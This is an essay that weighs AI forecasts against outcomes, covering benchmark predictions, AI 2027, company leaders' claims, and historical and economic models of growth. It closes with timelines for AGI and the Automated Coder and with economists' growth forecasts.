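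People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate in forecasting the AI benchmarks than people who expected such machines later. As in the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of short-run forecasts was little help in choosing between long-run views.

Extending a trend in scores also requires the right scale. Todd thinks he was too slow in early 2025 partly because he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model answers 2% of questions correctly and its odds of a correct answer double every six months. Its score then rises from 2% to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57% over three years. Someone who extended the first two-point gain in a straight line would predict only 14% at the end of that period.

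His other mistake was to average the trends before and after 2024. Even so, he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts.

### *AI 2027* and other inside views

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might come to automate its own research. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared their scenario with events in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and concluded that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. After sixteen months, the world was therefore roughly two to five months behind it.

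This is a close match for a scenario that many people considered extreme, though the authors were grading their own work. They had described the course of events they considered single most likely, and Todd notes that it came earlier than their median forecast, so we should expect actual progress to fall somewhat behind it. The scenario's boldest claims are about 2027 and later, and nobody can check those yet.

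Some of the people behind the scenario also did well in the AI Digest survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members came 10th, 16th and 41st (Kokotajlo) out of 413. They were more accurate than most on cybersecurity but expected too much progress on software repairs and AI research tasks. These ranks come only from staff who agreed to publish their names, so they may overstate how well the group did.

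Ajeya Cotra made ten forecasts for 2026 that covered a wider range of work. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, we would expect AI to manage five of the ten. By mid-August it had clearly managed two, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest kind of Olympiad problem. It had probably managed a simple computer game, and arguably a publishable mathematics paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

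Progress was uneven, however. Cotra found no good evidence that AI could organise a children's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was nowhere near organising a wedding. Cotra had also chosen easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI than other work. Judged on mathematics alone, Cotra's forecasts were far too cautious, but progress on party planning was roughly in line with them.

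### What company leaders predicted

The leaders of AI companies have private information about their models and an incentive to make them sound impressive. Their best-known claims have a mixed record.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024: AI probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
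| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025: AI may raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026 and marked only one correct, Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. None of the company leaders' predictions was marked correct. The site is a weak guide to the leaders' overall accuracy, because it selects the most prominent predictions and relies partly on AI models to grade them. Its decision not to mark Altman's prediction correct is also debatable, since many programmers were working with AI agents by the end of 2025.

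Amodei's prediction about code shows how much the scoring method matters. Seven months after he made it, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that it was probably not true even inside Anthropic. One member of the expert panel called the prediction "a fantastic dud". Daring Fireball had saved it hoping to laugh at it, but after a year its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that the prediction's main fault was being too simple. The prediction missed its deadline, but if it is scored by how late it was, it did much better than a forecast that AI would write little code for another decade.

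Todd scores leaders in this second way and considers them only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well. DeepMind's statement about Navier–Stokes fits this pattern if we ignore which company solved the problem.

The rule is generous, though, because it lets a prediction take up to three times as long as its author said. Under it, Amodei's warning about unemployment would have until 2040 to come true. Todd also chose the rule after seeing the results, and without a full list of what leaders had said. It seems reasonable for predictions about software over the next year or two, because leaders can see what their companies are about to release. There is little evidence that it works for predictions about the economy, whose outcomes depend on millions of other people.

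### Small effects on the economy

Forecasts of little change were wrong about benchmarks but have so far been right about economic growth and employment. Todd, like most forecasters, expected AI to have had no large effect on either by now, and finds that it has had none. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if recent growth continued. That would be a slowdown, but far from the mass unemployment some company leaders have described.

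Panel members expected slow effects because large organisations take years to change and because, when AI speeds up one part of a job, the parts it can't do become the bottleneck. One expert compared this to a boom in world shipping that makes any delay in the Suez Canal more expensive.

National totals can hide changes in particular groups. Murphy and colleagues describe the overall effect on employment as small, but they cite evidence of significant declines in hiring for entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

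People also began using AI at work somewhat faster than expected. Most of the panel thought it would assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. AI companies' revenue beat most forecasts by much more. This is consistent with the lack of a visible effect on GDP, because a company's revenue can triple and still be tiny compared with national output.

We can learn little about whose method was better from the success of the economic forecasts, because people with very different expectations of AI's abilities nearly all made the same prediction. The forecasts would have been a better test of the methods if optimists about AI had expected a boom by 2026 and sceptics had not.

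### How much can a few benchmarks prove?

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament look like overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters. If we read each probability as the chance of a result at least that good, and the four results were independent, the chance of all four was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. But the results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models caused all of them. If they were so closely linked that they would nearly always happen together, the chance of all four could have been as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

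The experts' forecasts implied a 1 in 500 chance of all four results if the results were independent, and up to a 1 in 12 chance if they were closely linked. The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65 in the first case and about 4 in the second. The true factor is probably nearer to 4. This is a good reason to give the experts more weight on AI benchmarks, but only a weak reason to do so on other technologies, especially given their climate forecasts.

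Later forecasts add less evidence than their number suggests because their outcomes are correlated. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems all measure mathematical ability, and scores on programming benchmarks rose along with mathematical performance. An unexpected slowdown in training would probably have made dozens of cautious forecasts look good at once.

Scoring long-range forecasts early also introduces a selection effect. Suppose two forecasters each name a different test in 2025 and say AI will pass it by 2030. If AI passes one test in 2026, we know at once that progress was faster than forecast. If it won't pass the other until 2035, we can't call that forecast too optimistic until 2030. In 2026, the settled forecasts about 2030 will therefore be mostly cases where people expected too little progress. Forecasts for dates that have already passed, such as the end of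 2025, avoid this problem, and in the AI Digest survey their errors were much smaller.

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. They include the share of people in rich countries who are in work, the size of the American software industry, and the cost of green hydrogen, which forecasters got wrong the first time.

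## What can past cases say about a technology without precedent?

No past technology could do nearly all the work that people do, so an outside view of AI with that ability must rely on past cases that differ from it in some important way. People usually compare it with the growth of rich economies, the growth of the world economy over thousands of years, earlier technologies such as electricity, or past predictions of catastrophe. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts.

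### Steady growth or accelerating growth?

Output per person in rich countries has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. Electricity, cars and computers all spread during that time without noticeably raising the rate. If this rate continues, people in 2100 will be about four times as rich as they are now. Explosive growth is usually defined as world output rising by 30% or more in a year. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. Judging by the historical record, growth that fast looks very unlikely.

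World economic growth looks different over a longer period. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The last column gives the implied yearly growth rate.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.1% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
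| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

A forecaster who looked only at the years since 1940 would expect growth of 3% to 5%. One who started from the year 0 would see growth rise almost seventyfold by 1975 and might expect it to keep rising.

That second forecaster would have been badly wrong in 1975. Up to then, each doubling had taken about 55% as long as the one before, on average. If that had continued, the next doubling would have taken about 8 years, the one after it 4.5, and all the remaining doublings together

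15 × 0.55 / (1 − 0.55) = 18 years.

World output would have become infinite in about 1993. Instead, the next doubling took 20 years.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a more careful model to world output since 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks such as plagues and wars. Its median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman didn't take this prediction literally, but concluded that an economy that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable and could either take off or collapse.

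Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and forecasting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, its misses would be scattered, not bunched together. His fitted curve rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, which would take growth of about 11% a year. Growth since 2019 has been nearer 3%.

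The early data are also very rough. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. In the discussion of the EA Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a participant who had modelled this history conceded that the data might be too poor for elaborate mathematics to add much to a verbal debate.

A newer version of Roodman's work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), presents explosive growth as the outside view and growth of 2.5% or less as the inside view, because the lower forecast depends on details such as slowing population growth. But someone who extends the last century of growth in rich countries is also taking an outside view, so we can't decide which forecast to believe by asking which one is the outside view. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth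 trends* also found it unclear whether to rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

### Growth in jumps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interpreted the same history as long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In his preferred model, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250 times, and industry about 140 times. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every one to two and a half weeks.

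The result depends heavily on how the periods are joined. When Hanson added them together without letting one blend into the next, the estimated doubling time for the next period ranged from about three weeks to four years. The timing of the next period is also uncertain. Hanson's preferred model put the end of the industrial period in 1976 or 1996, assuming it contained as many doublings as the hunting or farming period. Both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. The simpler model gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

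The two or three past jumps in the growth rate show that growth can speed up enormously, but they are too few to establish when it will do so again or whether AI would be the cause.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Growth theory may explain both records. In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) argues that for most of history more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century because families in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it if companies could use their output to build more AI workers.

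Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the condition for growth to accelerate. Suppose that doubling everything money can buy for production multiplies output by 2^β, and that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^r. Growth accelerates if

β + r > 1.

An estimate from American data puts r at about 0.32. Labour accounts for roughly 70% of production, and investment can't quickly produce more people, so β is now about 0.3. That makes r + β only 0.62. If AI could replace all labour, β might be close to 1 and r + β about 1.32. Doubling all the inputs would then multiply output by 2.5.

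On this theory, the last century is the right guide as long as most work needs people, and the longer record becomes more relevant if it doesn't. But economists developed the theory partly to fit this history, so its match with the history is only moderate evidence for it. Some economists think institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of people having ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy that has no new ideas and keeps buying AI workers. If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the hardware for one worker would have cost about $15,000 in 2023. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then grow by 30% a year. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, which is also within the published estimates, the economy would have had to invest all of its output. Cheaper chips have since made the calculation more favourable, but the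 result still depends on how much computing the brain needs, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu then rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth, assuming AI that can do nearly all work.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains from using it are too large, and England failed to keep its industrial machines from spreading abroad | Unlikely |
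| Land, energy or equipment will run short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | The last tasks to be automated add the most | Unlikely |
| AI won't reliably do what people want | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Official figures have been fairly accurate so far | Unlikely |
| Research will become too hard | More AI workers could raise growth without new ideas | Very unlikely |
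| People will prefer services from other people | This probably applies to only 5–10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are very far away | Very unlikely |

Even if each objection is unlikely to hold, it can be likely that at least one does. Suppose five objections are "unlikely" (15%) to prevent explosive growth and four are "very unlikely" (5%). If they were independent, the chance that none of them prevents it would be 0.85⁵ × 0.95⁴, or 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections tend to hold or fail together, which raises this figure. For example, if AI turns out to be less valuable than expected, governments will find it easier to restrict and companies will adopt it more slowly. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about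 as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low. By their account, Davidson's estimate was 30%.

They use an outside view too. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since early farming, and one serious bottleneck has appeared in that time: population stopped rising with output. A version of Laplace's rule then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true chance is lower for two reasons. First, growth can accelerate as long as β is above 0.68, which they think leaves plenty of room for some inputs to be scarce. Second, a rapidly growing supply of AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even if β were lower. They also looked at specific resources, such as land and energy, and found the evidence somewhat ambiguous. A search like this can easily miss the bottleneck that matters, since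 few people before the nineteenth century would have listed falling birth rates as a possible one.

Their reply about earlier technologies is stronger. Electricity, cars and computers each replaced some kinds of work and left people to do the rest. A technology that left almost nothing for people to do would differ from them in the way that matters most to the theory. But anyone who wants to set the record aside first has to show that AI can do this, and so far it can't.

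### How long electricity took

Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and half in about 1920. Factory productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, some forty years after Pearl Street opened. The economic historian Paul David made this history well known in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity.

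Much of the delay came from the factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative but still "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine the speed of its effects.

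Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and nine to test. Making discovery ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 years to only 9.3. They don't treat the length of trials as fixed, however, and want researchers to look for ways to shorten them safely. The COVID-19 vaccines showed that trials can be shortened safely.

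The main reply to the diffusion argument is that AI can help with its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI system might rewrite a company's software, train its staff or plan its reorganisation. Founders can also build new companies around AI without waiting for old ones to change. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, note that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. But programmers can start using a new tool in an afternoon, and a hospital can't reorganise that quickly. Sales of a tool also don't show how much more its users produce.

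Growth can also be fast when adoption is slow, if the total effect is large enough. In one version of Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output rises by a factor of 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply. If f is 10%, output rises a hundredfold. Over forty years, the time factories took to benefit from electricity, that is still growth of about 12% a year. Under more pessimistic assumptions, in which people keep a quarter of tasks and those tasks hold back the rest more severely, output rises only eightfold, or about 5% a year over the same period. Someone who expects growth to stay near 2.5% must therefore expect AI to leave people with more than a quarter of tasks, or to spread even more slowly than electricity did.

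The same model explains why explosive growth might be hard to see coming. Suppose AI takes over 1% of all tasks each year. This adds about 2% to output in the first year, but 23% in the year after AI reaches 90% of tasks, because automating each task then removes a larger share of what still limits production. These figures are probably too high, because they assume an unlimited supply of AI for every task it can do.

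### Predictions of catastrophe

A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people took the warning seriously, so we can't count every failed prediction as a mistake. Some people nonetheless dismiss warnings about AI because earlier predictions of catastrophe failed. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, for instance, recalls the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, and argues that talk of an apocalypse made a repairable problem seem beyond human control. It acknowledges, though, that the repairs took a great deal of work.

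Predictions of extinction are also subject to a selection effect. Nobody survives an extinction to record it, so every civilisation that looks back will find that all such predictions failed. Suppose a new invention has a 10% chance of killing everyone on each of 1,000 planets, and a 90% chance on each of another 1,000. People would survive on about 900 planets in the first group and 100 in the second, and all of these planets would have the same record of no extinctions.

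Survival may still be evidence of safety. Nine out of ten surviving planets are of the safer kind, so if survivors could equally well have lived on any of the 2,000 planets, they should think theirs is probably one of the safer ones. Philosophers disagree about whether we can reason like this, since we could never have observed our own extinction. Either way, a record of extinction predictions that never came true is much weaker evidence of safety than a record of bridge inspections with no collapses, because the inspectors would have lived to report a collapse.

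The selection effect doesn't excuse failed predictions of disasters that would have left survivors, such as famines, epidemics and financial collapses. We can score these predictions like any others, and people who have often been wrong about them deserve less trust. The 1960 forecast of infinite population is a fair example of a method that failed. We can also check forecasts of what will happen on the way to a catastrophe, such as which abilities AI will have by a given year.

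Even a perfect record of false alarms doesn't show that the next warning can be ignored. If 60 independent warnings of disaster had all been wrong, the 3/n rule would still allow a 5% chance that the next one is right. Such a record is a good reason to doubt someone who is certain of disaster, but a 5% chance of extinction would be a very serious risk.

In a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticised people for citing one unfounded fear from the past, such as a panic about coffee, as if it showed that fears about AI are unfounded too. One false alarm shows only that some warnings are wrong. To get a base rate, we would also have to count the warnings that came true.

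Anyone who cites failed warnings as evidence against AI safety researchers should also consider failed reassurances. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019, that AI would become more intelligent. This is an opponent's account, and even if Pinker was wrong about AI's abilities, he could still be right about its dangers.

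### When do forecasters expect AGI?

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave a date, assuming that this happens.

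The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that AGI would happen before 2100. Half of that probability falls by the median date, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% rather than 50%. Their later dates suggest that the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, although medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

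The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier and narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI meets this definition if it is so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland and colleagues gave their dates in August 2026, assuming that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date | Range |
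|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (middle 50%) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 (80%) |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 (80%) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 (80%) |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the milestones and conditions. An AI could replace programmers years before it could do the work of lawyers, managers and everyone else with a desk job, and most of a panel would then have to agree that it had reached that point. The panelists could also allow for regulation, which the AI Futures Project's dates leave out.

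The rest comes mostly from the choice of trend. The project's preferred simple method starts with how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes them 2 times as fast, that this figure minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The time left is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months,

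which leads to May 2028. If the doubling time were 10 months, the date would be early 2030. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, it would be spring 2029.

Both of those figures are in doubt. An Anthropic staff survey put the speed-up at about 4 times, while a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. The estimated doubling time rests on less than a year of survey answers. The group's dates had moved considerably in the months before. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026, and then to November 2027.

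### What do economists expect?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists and members of four other groups forecast the American economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). On average, the economists gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They also forecast growth assuming this happens. The table gives median forecasts of average yearly growth in 2045–2049, with the two groups of AI experts combined.

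| Group | Expected growth | Growth after rapid AI progress | 80% range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Official American forecasters expect less than 2% by then, so even the economists' main forecast includes some benefit from AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% now to 55% in 2050, with AI accounting for roughly half of the fall.

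The economists mostly explained their growth forecasts with outside views, citing the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, several also doubted double-digit growth because no developed country has ever sustained it. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

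Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu differ from the experts even more. They think AI that can do nearly all work has about an even chance of bringing 30% growth at some point this century, while the median economist gives only a 10% chance that growth will average more than 7% in the late 2040s. The two forecasts cover different periods, and one is for the world while the other is for the United States, but these differences explain only part of the gap.

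The economists' range seems too narrow. Long delays are a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but in this scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks more than fifteen years before the late 2040s. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, AI would add 5% to 12% a year even if its benefits took forty years to arrive. That model may be wrong, but there seems to be more than a small chance that it is roughly right.

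### What would change these forecasts?

Unless economic growth in the next year or two is extraordinary, it will be weak evidence about whether explosive growth is coming. Suppose people who think growth will one day be explosive give a 10% chance that American growth will exceed 5% in 2027, while people who expect growth to stay steady give 1%. If growth did exceed 5%, the evidence would favour the first group by 10 to 1. If it didn't, the evidence would favour the second group by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

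Measuring how much AI speeds up programmers is a quicker way to test the AI Futures Project's dates. If Kokotajlo's estimates are right, AI should make programmers about 6 times as fast by August 2027. With a doubling time of 10 months, they would be only about 3 times as fast. But for this test to work, surveys and experiments would have to agree much better than they do now. A trial that randomly assigned programmers at an AI company to work with or without AI would be more convincing than another staff survey.

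Programming is also unusually easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If such reviewers accept papers by later agents, there will be less reason to expect a long wait between an Automated Coder and AGI. The panel's later dates will look more plausible if agents keep failing at open-ended research while their programming scores rise.

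The most useful evidence on the diffusion argument will come from organizations that are slow to change, such as hospitals, building firms and government offices. Researchers could measure how long most of these employers take to use AI for a job once it can do that job reliably and cheaply. A typical delay of twenty years would support the comparison with electricity, while a delay of two or three years would make it a poor one.

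Rapid progress by 2030 would allow the clearest test of the economists' forecasts. If American growth were still below 4% ten years later, Erdil and Besiroglu's model would have failed under the conditions it was meant for. If growth passed 10%, the last century of steady growth would have been the wrong record to forecast from.
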